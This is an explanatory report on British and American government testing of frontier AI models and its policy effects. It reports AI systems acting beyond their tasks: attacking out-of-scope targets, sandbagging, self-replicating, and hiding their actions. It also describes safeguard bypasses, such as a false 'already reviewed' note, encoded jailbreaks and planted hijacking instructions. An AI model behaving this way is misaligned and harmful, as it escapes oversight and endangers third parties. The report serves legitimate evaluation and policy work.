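
The Claude 3.5 Sonnet test was the first pre-deployment evaluation that the British and American institutes published together. Anthropic's *Claude 3 Model Card October Addendum* confirms that both tested the model before release and adds that METR made its own assessment. The institutes published a second joint evaluation, of OpenAI's o1, on 18 December 2024.

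| | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 2024 | Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who published | Both institutes | UK AISI |
| Subjects covered | Biology, cyber, software and AI development, safeguards | Cyber |
| Budget for agents | A fixed number of messages | Up to 100 million tokens on the range |
| Comparison models | Three similar models | Several, with progress plotted against tokens spent |
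| Public report | Four weeks after release | Six days after the company announced the model |

The tests have become much more demanding. In 2024 the institutes acknowledged spending far less on each task than a human worker would have cost, so their results might understate the models' abilities. By 2026 UK AISI was giving agents budgets large enough for a full day's human work and showing how the results changed with the budget.

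The 2024 report is more useful to other scientists than the Mythos report because it sets out its methods at length and covers four subjects. The Mythos report is short and deals only with hacking, but security staff could read it within a week of the announcement and act on its advice. UK AISI may have tested the model for other dangers and kept the results private, as it did with biology in 2024.

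The newer Mythos checkpoint also showed a weakness in testing a model only once, shortly before launch. This later version of the same model got better results without a new release, and AISI concluded that such versions can meaningfully change its estimates. Testers therefore need access to later versions too.

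## What the testing has found, and which decisions it changed

The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, brought together two years of British test results. Models had become much better at hacking, laboratory science and programming. Their safeguards had become harder to break, though the institute's staff still found a way past every one they tested. Most of the results since then are more alarming. It is much harder to establish which decisions the testing changed, because ministers and companies rarely say what they would have done without it.

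### Hacking

By 2025, models completed about half of UK AISI's apprentice-level cyber tasks, up from under 9% in 2023, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. A model also finished an expert-level task for the first time in 2025. Models could complete hour-long software tasks more than 40% of the time, up from less than 5% two years earlier.

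UK AISI also tracks the length of the cyber tasks that models can complete on their own, measured by the time a human expert would need. The December report put the doubling time for that length at roughly eight months. By February 2026 the institute had cut its estimate to under five months, and the strongest models since then have improved faster still, according to IT Pro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*. In April ministers told businesses that the doubling time was four months, Quinn reported for the technology site Digit.

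These revisions make a large difference over a year or two. The table shows what each doubling time would mean for a model that can now complete a one-hour task.

| Doubling time | Task length after one year | Task length after two years |
|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 2.8 hours | 8 hours |
| 5 months | 5.3 hours | 28 hours |
| 4 months | 8 hours | 64 hours |

Even the small difference between "under five months" and "four months" can more than double the two-year figure. All these estimates come from fitting a trend to a fairly small number of models, so one unusually good release can shift them. They are therefore poor evidence about 2028, though they are good evidence that progress sped up in early 2026.

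### Safeguards

The institute's red team tests safeguards by looking for a *universal jailbreak*, a single method that gets round a model's safety rules for many different requests. The time the team needed to find one rose about 40-fold between one generation of models and the next, from minutes to several hours.

The government called this "huge strides", and it is a real improvement. Someone who wants dangerous advice on an impulse will probably give up long before seven hours are up, but a determined group would keep going, and seven hours is less than one working day for a specialist. The figure measures only the time it takes to find the first jailbreak. If the finder posts it online, anyone else can use it in minutes until the developer notices.

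Protection also varied widely between companies, so the 40-fold figure is a poor guide to the weakest models on sale, which criminals can choose to attack.

### Biology and persuasion

By late 2025, models were beating researchers with doctorates on tests of scientific knowledge. More worryingly, they were helping untrained people succeed at laboratory work they could not have done before.

In UK AISI's persuasion study in *Science*, nearly 77,000 people discussed political issues with 19 models. Extra training aimed at persuasion made the models more convincing but also tended to make them less accurate. In June 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues from the institute and the University of Oxford reported in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* that AI systems beat debate champions and were nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations.

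The donations were in real money, which makes the result stronger evidence than a survey in which people say they have changed their minds. But it may not apply to an election campaign, where most voters can leave the conversation.

### Actions that nobody requested

The institute also tests for abilities a model would need to escape human control. Success rates on self-replication tests, in which a model tries to copy itself to other machines, rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025. Some models could also *sandbag*, or deliberately do badly in a test, when told to, but the testers found no evidence of any model trying to sandbag or copy itself unprompted.

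Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body* noted that the models showed these abilities only in tightly controlled experiments. By August 2026, Eastern Eye, a British Asian newspaper, was reporting tests in which AI systems had attempted cyberattacks, created fake identities and hidden what they were doing, all without instructions. These behaviours are not self-replication, but they make the broader picture less reassuring.

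UK AISI measured one such behaviour in OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and published the results in September 2026. Testers gave a pre-release version of the model a hacking task in a fully simulated environment, with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off. According to the technology site The Next Web, the model carried out a supply-chain attack on targets outside the task in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. In a supply-chain attack, the attacker tampers with software that other people will install.

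The two percentages would fit 14 and 3 runs out of 48, although the actual counts may be larger. Even with only 48 runs for each model, a gap that wide would arise by chance less than 1% of the time, so it is reasonable to conclude that Astra was more likely to do this in that test. The result doesn't show how often Astra would do it for ordinary customers, because they get the model with its classifiers on.

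### What the Americans found

The best-known published results from CAISI's 40 or more evaluations are about Chinese models.

For *Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models* (2025), CAISI compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with American ones. The widest gaps in ability were in software engineering and hacking, where the best American model solved over 20% more tasks. With a common jailbreaking technique, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on that model were also 12 times as likely as the American ones to follow malicious instructions planted in the material they were working on. In simulations, some of the hijacked agents sent phishing emails or ran malware.

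CAISI later tested Kimi K2 Thinking, from another Chinese company, Moonshot AI. It judged the model the most capable from China at the time of its release, but behind the leading American models.

These reports are useful to a business choosing a model, and outsiders could check the hijacking result. The reports were also convenient for the administration, whose commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, presented the DeepSeek evaluation as proof that American AI dominates. That doesn't make the numbers wrong, but CAISI has published much less about the failings of American models, so readers can't tell how the American companies compare with one another.

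### Sorting the effects

A decision that follows a finding may be unrelated to it. The effects below are *documented* if the decision-makers publicly cited the finding, *claimed* if someone with an interest in the matter says there was an effect but outsiders can't check it, and *unknown* otherwise.

| Decision or change | Which institute's work | Effect of the testing |
|---|---|---|
| Repairs to safeguards and products at OpenAI and Anthropic | Both | Claimed, with technical detail |
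| British ministers' warning to businesses, April 2026 | UK AISI | Documented |
| American export restrictions on two Anthropic models, June 2026 | CAISI | Unknown, reportedly small |
| Delay of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, 2026 | CAISI | Unknown, reportedly small |
| Burnham's call for an agreement among the G20, November 2026 | UK AISI | Documented |
| Anthropic's six-week delay, November 2026 | UK AISI | Unknown |

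### Repairs by the developers

When the Trends Report came out, Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, said the institute worked with developers to "find vulnerabilities and fix them before they are widely used". Eastern Eye reported that the institute's findings were helping developers strengthen their safety measures. Neither statement identifies a fault or a date, so nobody could check it.

The developers have given better evidence. In September 2025 OpenAI reported in *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* that CAISI's staff had found two previously unknown flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that can operate a computer for its user. An intruder who combined the flaws with a hijacking attack could take over the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites they had logged into. The attack worked about half the time. OpenAI says it fixed the flaws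 within one business day.

UK AISI worked on OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse and sent the company more than a dozen reports of weaknesses. OpenAI says some of these reports led to changes in the software or in the classifiers.

Anthropic gave a similar account the same month, in its post about working with the two institutes. The testers found they could get harmful material past an early classifier by adding a false note saying a human had already reviewed it. Anthropic patched that weakness. The testers also built a universal jailbreak that disguised harmful conversations by encoding them. The company says this led it to redesign part of its system, because a patch for one jailbreak would have left similar ones working.

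The companies probably did make these repairs. They benefit from appearing responsive, but their accounts describe specific faults, and a company gains little by inventing a flaw that let strangers take over its customers' sessions. Outsiders know much less about how well the repairs lasted, because neither company published a later test in which the institutes tried the same attacks again. Outsiders also don't know how many reports the companies received and did not act on.

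### The British warning to businesses

On 15 April 2026, Liz Kendall, then the technology secretary, and Dan Jarvis, the security minister, published *AI cyber threats*, an open letter to business leaders (Kendall and Jarvis, 2026). They warned that serious attacks had until then depended on a few highly skilled criminals, and that new AI models were becoming able to do the same work. They cited UK AISI's finding that Anthropic's Mythos was "substantially more capable at cyber offence" than any earlier model, as the law firm Wiggin noted. They also cited the institute's four-month doubling time. They told companies to follow official security guidance and use the services of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC).

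The clearest case of a test result leading to government action is the ministers' letter, which included findings on Mythos that the institute had published only days before.

The ministers might well have written to businesses anyway. Anthropic had already announced that Mythos could find weaknesses in every major operating system and web browser, and had kept it from general release. UK AISI added independent confirmation. A company that calls its own product too dangerous to release is also advertising it, so ministers had good reason to want a second opinion before alarming businesses across the country.

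The letter's effect on businesses is unknown. Its advice was mostly standard, and companies that had ignored such advice for years could keep ignoring it. According to IT Pro, the NCSC received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November 2026 than in the previous six months combined. The increase gives no sign that the warning was enough, but it doesn't prove the warning failed, because attackers were getting better tools and victims may have become more likely to notice and report the use of AI.

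Other official warnings are harder to trace to the tests. Ritchie writes in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level* that the chancellor told banks to prepare for a major security event after Mythos had found thousands of new vulnerabilities. Those discoveries came from using the model, and the chancellor could have learned of them from Anthropic.

### The American restrictions

The American government has gone further than the British one by restricting models. In June 2026 the Commerce Department limited exports of two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable. Transformer's view that CAISI's tests had little influence on that decision partly fits the dates. Officials restricted both models although CAISI had apparently tested only one, so they can't have relied on its results alone. CAISI had tested that model only days earlier, which left very little time to check the transcripts and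 turn the results into advice on export policy.

CAISI's tests reportedly had little influence on the delay of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 as well. The centre's assessments of the American models are not public, and it stopped publishing new assessments that June, so outsiders can't compare its findings with what officials did. An unpublished memo might still show that the results changed someone's mind in the White House.

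In the American cases, the government was willing to restrict models and had a testing laboratory in the same department, but it reportedly made its decisions mostly without the laboratory. This weakens the common assumption that a government needs only better evidence of danger before it will act.

### The letter of 29 November 2026

UK AISI's most influential document of 2026 was a four-page letter about the use of AI to develop AI, and it contained few test results. The institute's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, sent the letter, dated 29 November, to Andy Burnham.

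The directors were concerned about a feedback loop. Developers use their models to write code and run experiments, which helps them build better models that can do more of the research. If AI eventually did all of this without people, the result would be *recursive self-improvement*. The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer*, published with the letter, explains the idea. People still set the research priorities and judge which results to pursue, and progress could slow down as well as speed up.

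Much of the evidence came from the developers. The business site Inc. Russia summarised it in some detail:

- At Anthropic, Claude did most of the work on 26% of research tasks in August 2026, under human supervision. The figure was below 1% in February.
- More than 90% of Anthropic's research already involved AI substantially, though the company had recorded no fully autonomous development of a new model.
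- At OpenAI, the average researcher was directing agents that did the equivalent of almost six eight-hour working days every day, up from about half a day at the start of the year.
- OpenAI's agents used computing worth about twice what the company paid its researchers in September, leaving out shares.

The OpenAI figures show a twelvefold rise within a year, but six days' worth of agent work has less value than six days of a good researcher's time if much of it turns out to be useless. The comparison with pay also favours the agents, because OpenAI valued their computing at the prices it charges customers and left out the shares that make up much of its researchers' income.

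The directors concluded from these figures and three years of the institute's own research that AI progress could speed up substantially as early as 2027. This could be dangerous even without full automation. If agents write more code than people can check, a company has to use other AI systems to check it, and a mistake those systems miss can affect the next generation of models.

They also said there are "no known methods" for ensuring that a model consistently acts as its developers intend, as quoted in *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026). They saw no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would work on much more capable systems.

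They argue that companies increasingly use their best models internally for months before releasing them, and may never release some of them. An institute that tests models shortly before launch would then learn about the most important ones late or not at all.

The directors were uncertain because a shortage of computing power or new training data might slow progress, as might the models' difficulty in interpreting ambiguous results. They also acknowledged that much of the evidence consisted of developers' internal estimates. These could be too high or too low, since a company raising money may want its models to look powerful, while one worried about regulation may prefer them to look harmless.

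### What prompted it, and what Burnham did

Jade Leung, then the institute's chief technology officer, had already told The New York Times in May that the speed of the technology compared with governments kept her up at night. By November, the developers' own figures had made that worry far more concrete. Drawing on the letter, Burnham said that recursive self-improvement had "come a lot closer in recent months".

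In the week before the letter, a cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits and state pensions, forced some of its services offline and made the subject much more urgent. Burnham told MPs that the attackers had used AI tools. While investigations continued, 10 Downing Street said only that the speed and nature of the attack suggested the use of AI.

Burnham's response on AI development itself was mostly diplomatic. He announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and promised to put AI at the top of the agenda when Britain leads the G20 in 2027. He wants the group to agree a "Manchester Compact" with four aims:

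- People can tell when AI is going wrong and step in.
- Developers tell governments and the public about the risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves the public and stays out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

He also offered UK AISI's expertise to other countries. The institute will draft voluntary standards on monitoring advanced models, being open about automated research and managing risk. None of this binds developers yet. The leaders' summit is not until November 2027, and Burnham acknowledged that the world couldn't wait for it, according to The Straits Times.

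The measures with legal force are meant to defend computer systems. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would require essential services to report serious attacks within 24 hours, and Burnham ordered a review of every department's defences. The attack is at least as plausible a reason for these measures as the letter.

The letter, dated 29 November, can't have led to the extra money for UK AISI, which the chancellor announced in October. It also wasn't Burnham's only source on the subject, because he had spoken to Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind on 28 November.

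Some commentators still thought it had changed Burnham. The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* collected several of their views. Tom Ough of UnHerd wrote that Burnham had become "truly exercised" about AI only after the attack and the letter, and that this reflected poorly on him. The Financial Times saw a significant shift in a prime minister who had treated AI as a side issue when he took office in July. Stuart Harvey, who runs the data company Datactic, told IT Pro that the government should go further and consider making transparency a condition of operating in Britain.

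On the day Burnham spoke to MPs, Amodei said Anthropic would delay the next stage of developing its latest model by six weeks to make it safer. WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*, an Associated Press story, reports the two events together but doesn't say one caused the other. Amodei may have discussed the delay with Burnham on the Saturday, or he may have decided on it weeks before for other reasons.

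The letter changed what a prime minister said and what he put on his agenda, and he quoted it. But he was responding mainly to the directors' judgement and to numbers that companies had chosen to share. This is an argument for giving an institute access to developers' internal records as well as their models. It also means that two companies supplied much of the evidence the British government used to form its view of them.

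### Does testing only make the companies look good?

Critics argue that developers get something valuable from these institutes and give up very little. A company can tell customers and ministers that government experts examined its model. Many people will take this to mean that the model is safe, although UK AISI says its tests do not show that. If the results are bad, the company can still release the model, and no developer has publicly cancelled a release because of an institute's findings. These critics therefore see the testing as mainly free advertising, and say it also lets ministers put off writing a law.

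The treatment of Astra fits that description fairly well. In September opposition MPs asked Burnham about a Financial Times report that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from UK AISI. The Cabinet Office replied, according to LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’*, that the institute had tested Astra the previous week, before its public release. The government was using the fact that a test had happened as reassurance. The public learned only later that month that, in more than a quarter of one set of runs, the model had attacked targets nobody had asked it to attack.

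Ritchie concludes that Labour should keep its 2024 manifesto promise of binding regulation for the few companies that develop the most powerful models. The Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee has been milder, asking the government whether voluntary commitments are still sufficient after a serious incident.

Defenders of the institutes reply that critics judge them as regulators, when their job is to provide information and was never to stop releases. They add that the public can't see much of the institutes' best work. If testers find a way to get weapons advice out of a model and the developer fixes it before launch, the public sees no effect, and publishing the details might teach someone else how to do it. UK AISI says on its website that its work is too sensitive for it to publish the full scope of its methods.

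The OpenAI and Anthropic repairs show that such private fixes do occur, so the claim that testing changes nothing is wrong. Still, the defence has a weakness, because an institute could say its successes were secret whether it had prevented a hundred disasters or none.

The companies' behaviour in September is also unclear evidence of whether the tests constrain them or just give them good publicity. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, writes that Anthropic declined twice within a month to submit a model, and that OpenAI was reportedly going to withhold a new one too. If the tests brought only good publicity, the companies would probably want more of them. But they may have had other reasons to hold back, such as pressure from Washington or worries about security after the summer's incidents. And if a company can skip a test without consequence, the test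 can't be a serious constraint.

### Evidence that would decide it

The most useful evidence would be a register that records each serious weakness, how severe it was, when the institute told the developer, and what the developer did and when. Software security researchers already work in a similar way, commonly giving a company about 90 days to fix a flaw before they publish it. An institute could wait longer and leave out the dangerous details, but still publish the share of serious findings that developers fixed before release. The higher that share, the more it would support the defenders over the critics.

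The institute would also have to repeat its attacks on the released version, because a company can record a fix that blocks one wording of a request but not another. If the old attacks, with small changes, still worked on most released models, a register of completed fixes would be little evidence that the problems had been solved.

Showing whether testing changed a release decision requires a different kind of record, made before the test begins. The developer could tell the institute in confidence when it plans to release the model and with what safeguards, and an auditor could later compare the plan with what happened. Even 40 cases could be informative. If testing led developers to delay one release in ten, the chance of finding no delays in 40 pre-release tests would be about 1.5%, so an auditor who found none could be fairly confident that delays were rarer than one in ten. The comparison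 would miss cases in which a company had already planned a later date because it expected the test to find something.

Comparing tested models with untested ones could overstate the institutes' effect, because companies that volunteer for testing are probably more careful to begin with. Their models might have stronger safeguards even if the institutes contributed nothing. A more reliable comparison would follow the same model before and after an institute reports its findings, and compare the weaknesses it reported with similar ones that it held back for a short time. Few testers would agree to hold back a dangerous weakness, so this could only work for minor ones.

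Researchers could also test the critics' claim about credibility with an inexpensive experiment. They could show two randomly chosen groups the same description of a model and tell only one group that a government institute had tested it. If that group thought the model much safer without seeing any results, that would support the critics' claim. Researchers could then check whether adding a plain sentence about the institute's findings removes the effect.

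Somebody independent would have to see the confidential records. In Britain, that could be a parliamentary committee with security clearance or the National Audit Office, which examines public spending. Relations with Parliament would need to improve first. In a letter published by UK Parliament, a Commons committee studying AI and the workforce complained that it had asked UK AISI for a meeting in July 2026 and got no confirmation until September. The institute then offered a date in the recess, when MPs would be away.

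## Joint testing between countries

A test result is more convincing if a second team can reproduce it. Since 2024, an international network of institutes has tried this several times, but its members have often scored the same model differently because they set up the test differently.

### The network

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. In December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The new name is accurate, since the members mostly compare ways of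 testing and don't decide whether a model is fit for release.

In February 2026 the members published eight points of agreement, which are listed in UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. They agreed, among other things, that testers should state their aim in advance and that others should be able to repeat the work, but they couldn't agree on how flexible a standard report template should be. In July they presented their first guidance document at a meeting in Seoul, and they plan to concentrate on agents next, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

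The United States has taken part unevenly. It led the first joint exercise with Britain and Singapore but isn't listed as a participant in the next two, although one of those used CAISI's version of a set of hacking tasks. CAISI also hosted the San Diego meeting. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) credits CAISI with founding the network and says that it takes part to promote practices that "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". This aim is awkward for a scientific network, because its measurements should come out the same whoever makes them.

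Members have published three exercises as a network, and South Korea and Singapore have run another by themselves.

| Exercise | Who ran the tests | Models | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, October–November 2024 | United States, Britain, Singapore | Llama 3.1 405B | School maths, reading comprehension and a test in 14 languages |
| Languages, published February 2025 | Singapore, with partial repeats by Japan and Australia | Mistral Large, Gemma 2 | About 700 prompts in each of up to ten languages |
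| Agents, published July 2025 | Singapore for data leaks and fraud; Britain, the EU and Australia for hacking | Two unnamed models in each part | 156 leak and fraud tasks in nine languages; 119 hacking tasks |
| Data leaks, published January 2026 | South Korea, Singapore | Three unnamed models | 11 office, customer-service and personal scenarios |

### One model, three scores

The pilot used easy public tests because the teams wanted to compare their methods, not learn anything new about the model. On the maths problems, the model first scored 89.9% in Singapore's test and 96.4% in the American one. The teams shared their code and records, and traced the gap to differences in the limit on answer length and in the software that picked out the final answer. After they aligned both, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%, which showed that the original set-up had made the model's error rate look more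 than two and a half times as high.

The reading test produced a wider gap, though no team had made a mistake. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* reports that the American team scored the model at 82.7%, Singapore's at 77.5% and Britain's at 73.3%. The American team had asked the model to reason step by step and had spent longer improving the instructions. The British and American margins of error were both under half a point, but they presumably covered only chance variation within one set-up, so they did not show that another competent team could get a result nine points away.

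An official worried about misuse should prefer the American score, since criminals also work on their prompts, but a business that plans to give the model simple instructions might learn more from the British one.

### Translation and marking

Singapore, Japan and Britain led the second exercise. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes presented it in Paris, in *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025). The nine participants wanted to know whether safeguards worked as well in other languages as in English. They translated more than 6,000 prompts on privacy, crime, intellectual property and attempts to bypass the safeguards.

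*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that the two models' safeguards were usually slightly weaker outside English, and weakest against attempts to bypass them. On average, human markers accepted 85.1% of one model's answers and 73.7% of the other's. For both models, every language came within about 10 to 15% of English.

A third AI model also marked the answers and disagreed with the humans on 18.9% of those in Japanese and 15% of those in Telugu, an Indian language. It often accepted answers that began with a warning and then gave the harmful information. If all the Japanese errors had been in the same direction, they would have shifted the result by more than the gap between languages that the exercise was meant to measure.

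Accurately translated prompts didn't always make valid tests. The Canadian team judged the Cantonese answers by the law and customs that apply to Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. One prompt on copyright involved T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, which came out of copyright in Canada in 2016, so helping someone copy the poem there would not have been wrong.

### When the models use tools

The third exercise tested agents, and the network published the results at a meeting in Vancouver, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). The testers now had to translate software tools as well as prompts. Sometimes they translated a name in the task but not in the tool that had to look it up, so the tool failed.

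*Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) explains that an agent could fail some harmless tasks simply because it couldn't operate the tools. Such failures could lower a model's safety score. About 30% of the harmless tasks in English failed in execution, so the average pass rates of roughly 46% for one model and 23% for the other partly measure how well the models operate tools. A low score in one language may also reflect a bad translation.

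Two AI models marked the agents' work this time. Depending on the language, one disagreed with the human markers in 15 to 36% of cases and the other in 23 to 41%. Both were usually too lenient, but in Mandarin they were stricter than the humans, so the same correction would not work for every language.

In the hacking part of the exercise, changing the agents' instructions or removing one of their tools made no significant difference to the overall success rate. The choice of task set mattered most. One model did worse when the testers raised its *temperature*, which makes its output more random.

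Doubling the token budget from 2.5 million to 5 million also had very little effect, even though one model had used up its budget in about 81% of its failed attempts at the harder task set. By 2026, UK AISI had found that newer models could do much longer hacking tasks with 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million. If the network had made the smaller budget a permanent rule based on its 2025 results, its members would now be underestimating the best models.

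### South Korea and Singapore disagree

South Korea and Singapore then tested whether agents leak private data during ordinary work, such as handling a refund or preparing for a new employee's first day. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026) explains that the two countries agreed on the scenarios and the main marking criteria but built their test environments separately to see whether this affected the findings. Each institute ran every scenario ten times with each of the three models. The figures below come from Singapore AISI's *Testing AI Agents for Data Leakage Risks in Realistic Tasks* (2026).

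| Model | Runs fully correct and safe, Singapore | Runs fully correct and safe, South Korea | Safety criteria met, Singapore | Safety criteria met, South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 39.4% | 8.2% | 84.1% | 79.4% |
| B | 13.6% | 2.9% | 69.5% | 59.5% |
| C | 2.1% | 0% | 63.5% | 59.6% |

Part of the gap comes from the scoring rule, which magnifies moderate differences on individual criteria. Each task had between 5 and 15 criteria, and a run counted as fully correct and safe only if the agent met all of them. Model A met about 85% of the correctness criteria in Singapore and 73% in South Korea. If a task had ten independent criteria, those rates would give a perfect run about 20% of the time in Singapore and 4% in South Korea, because $0.85^{10} \approx 0.20$ and $0.73^{10} \approx 0.04$.

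An AI model played the user in both set-ups, but South Korea's agents had to call it as they would a tool, while Singapore's software alternated between the agent and the user. This difference may have affected how quickly the agents reached their turn limit.

Model C's safety figures are almost the same in the two countries, but the similarity is not very informative because in South Korea the model failed so early in most tasks that 82% of the safety criteria never applied. For example, an agent can't leak information in an email if it fails to send the email.

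Both institutes ranked the models in the same order by share of perfect runs, so a buyer choosing among them could have used either set of results. But a regulator that required 30% of runs to be perfect would have approved Model A based on Singapore's results and rejected it based on South Korea's.

### Accepting another country's test

Under *mutual recognition*, one country accepts another country's test instead of repeating it. OECD members have done this with chemicals since 1981. If a laboratory follows the agreed methods and quality rules, other members accept its safety data, but each government still decides whether to allow the chemical. An AI agreement could work the same way. Britain could accept American measurements of a model's hacking ability and still reach its own view of the danger.

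The network's July guidance, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (NAAIMES, 2026), is a start on common methods. Under it, testers should keep full records, including the model version, the settings and the exact version of the code. They should mark every model's answers by the same rules, but may vary the prompts if they want each model's best performance. They should also improve their prompts on one set of questions and take the final score from another.

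These rules would have made the pilot's discrepancies easier to trace. But the guidance doesn't cover attempts to break safeguards or trials with human participants, and it leaves problems specific to AI agents to other documents. Those are the tests governments most need when a model might help with a cyberattack or a weapon.

Institutes that share a method also need to test the same version of a model, because results from a version without safeguards aren't comparable with results from the public one. Microsoft has signed similar agreements with CAISI and UK AISI, according to Reuters' *Microsoft, Google and xAI to give US government early access*, so those two could probably arrange comparable tests of its models. The network's exercises have given institutes little practice at this, because the models named in the reports are all open-weight and the reports don't show which model got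 which safety score.

Officials would also need to see enough of each other's evidence to trust it. Canada's institute recommends openness about a test's purpose and methods but would withhold dangerous material, such as data on chemical weapons and details of successful attacks on safeguards. Institutes could share some of this material through secure channels if developers and security services agreed. The White House's secrecy about its testing framework makes it harder to agree on common methods.

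Independence is the hardest condition to meet. A foreign government would have to believe that CAISI's staff could report a serious fault in an American model even if the White House disliked the result, and the halt to CAISI's publications in 2026 makes that harder to believe. British testers also work for a minister. In chemical testing, governments inspect the laboratories and review one another's inspection systems. AI institutes could let foreign colleagues choose a few completed tests at random and rerun them from the original records. They already do something similar on a small scale. In the third exercise, for example, Australia, Japan and South Korea checked Singapore's marking of the English tasks.

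### Specialise or repeat?

Ten institutes can't all become expert in viruses, hacking and fraud, and developers would be reluctant to give ten teams early access to every model. The members already divide some of the work. In the agent exercise, Singapore led the testing on leaks and fraud, Britain led the testing on hacking, and six members shared the analysis of the hacking results. A specialist institute can also keep a team together for years and build tests that a generalist couldn't afford.

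Singapore's pilot score shows how easily a competent team can publish a wrong number if nobody else runs the test. If each institute has a 20% chance of missing a dangerous ability, two institutes working independently would both miss it only 4% of the time. If they used the same faulty software, the chance that both miss it could stay at 20%, so the second team should build at least part of its test itself, as South Korea and Singapore did.

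Having more than one institute run the same tests also protects against political pressure. When CAISI stopped publishing, UK AISI continued to publish its results on hacking ability, so the other members still had public results to use.

The best arrangement is probably a lead institute for each subject and a second one able to repeat its most important tests. France's institute recommends that testers with limited resources start with light tests and go deeper only where those find something. Few institutes could serve as the second one for biological weapons, because few governments have both the secret knowledge and the willingness to share it.

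### What smaller institutes add

Smaller institutes can contribute without a supercomputer or early access to an unreleased model. Kenya's team wrote ten fraud tasks and the accompanying tools for the agent exercise. Australia joined the language exercise before it had its own institute, using researchers from Data61, part of its national science agency, according to the Australian government's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025).

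Local speakers notice failures that an English test would miss. When asked in Telugu whether a man in Yokohama was someone's parent, one model gave a nonsensical reply, then switched to English and discussed an American film star's home in Reykjavik. In Swahili, the two models' scores differed by up to 31 percentage points in some categories. A Kenyan company choosing between them would therefore learn much more from Kenya's results than from an English average.

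Singapore's institute also wants testers to examine complete products, with their data sources, filters and tools, because that is what people use. Singapore AISI's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) sets out the approach. A small institute could test a local bank's chatbot this way with only the bank's permission. The British and American institutes are unlikely to test such local products on its behalf.

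China is outside the network. Its closest equivalent to an institute, the China AI Safety and Development Association, launched in 2025 as a coalition of existing research bodies. Network members can test China's open-weight models without Chinese help, but they have no shared way to check Chinese tests of unreleased models. Full recognition looks unlikely while the United States treats the network as a way to counter authoritarian influence. A joint test of an open-weight model on public questions, like the 2024 pilot, would be much easier to start with, because neither side would have to reveal secrets.

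## What limits testing as it grows

An institute needs more staff to test more AI models, and its staff also have to replace tests that have become too easy. A larger budget can pay for both, but it helps much less with models that can detect when they are being tested, or with tests that harm outsiders.

### A simple model of the workload

Suppose an institute tests $M$ models a year in $D$ risk areas, such as hacking and biology. Testing one model in one area takes $e$ person-weeks, and renewing the tests in one area takes $u$ person-weeks a year. The year's work is then

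$$W = M \times D \times e + D \times u.$$

The table uses invented values of five risk areas and six person-weeks per test, and assumes each person works 44 weeks a year.

| Situation | $M$ | $u$ | Person-weeks a year | Staff needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10 | 100 | 800 | 18 |
| Six times as many models | 60 | 100 | 2,300 | 52 |
| Tests need twice as much renewal | 10 | 200 | 1,300 | 30 |

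At the starting point, renewing the tests takes 500 of the 800 person-weeks. If that work doubles, the institute needs over 60% more staff to test the same number of models. Testing about 17 more models would take the same 500 extra person-weeks, so replacing outgrown tests can easily take more work than adding models. A fee that covered only the hours spent on each evaluation would leave most of this institute's work unfunded.

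In 2024 the AI Safety Institute wrote that its first sets of tests had taken "thousands of hours" to build. In an account of its methods, the institute said it limited the number of models it tested by choosing those likely to match or beat the best available. That is a sensible way to keep $M$ small, but it probably raises $u$, because the most capable models are the ones for which existing tests become too easy.

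UK AISI's 100 or more technical staff could do the testing in any row of the table if they did nothing else, but many of them do research. CAISI's few dozen people would struggle to do the testing in the second row.

### Tests that last only months

After Anthropic's Mythos Preview finished the practice network "The Last Ones" in April 2026, UK AISI built a series of harder ones. The hardest, Zero Energy, simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research. It has stronger security than "The Last Ones", and its builders did not deliberately leave a way in.

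Zero Energy, a UK cybersecurity test, took five months to design, build and secure, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that the institute had predicted no model released in 2026 would solve it. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra solved it the first time the institute used the test.

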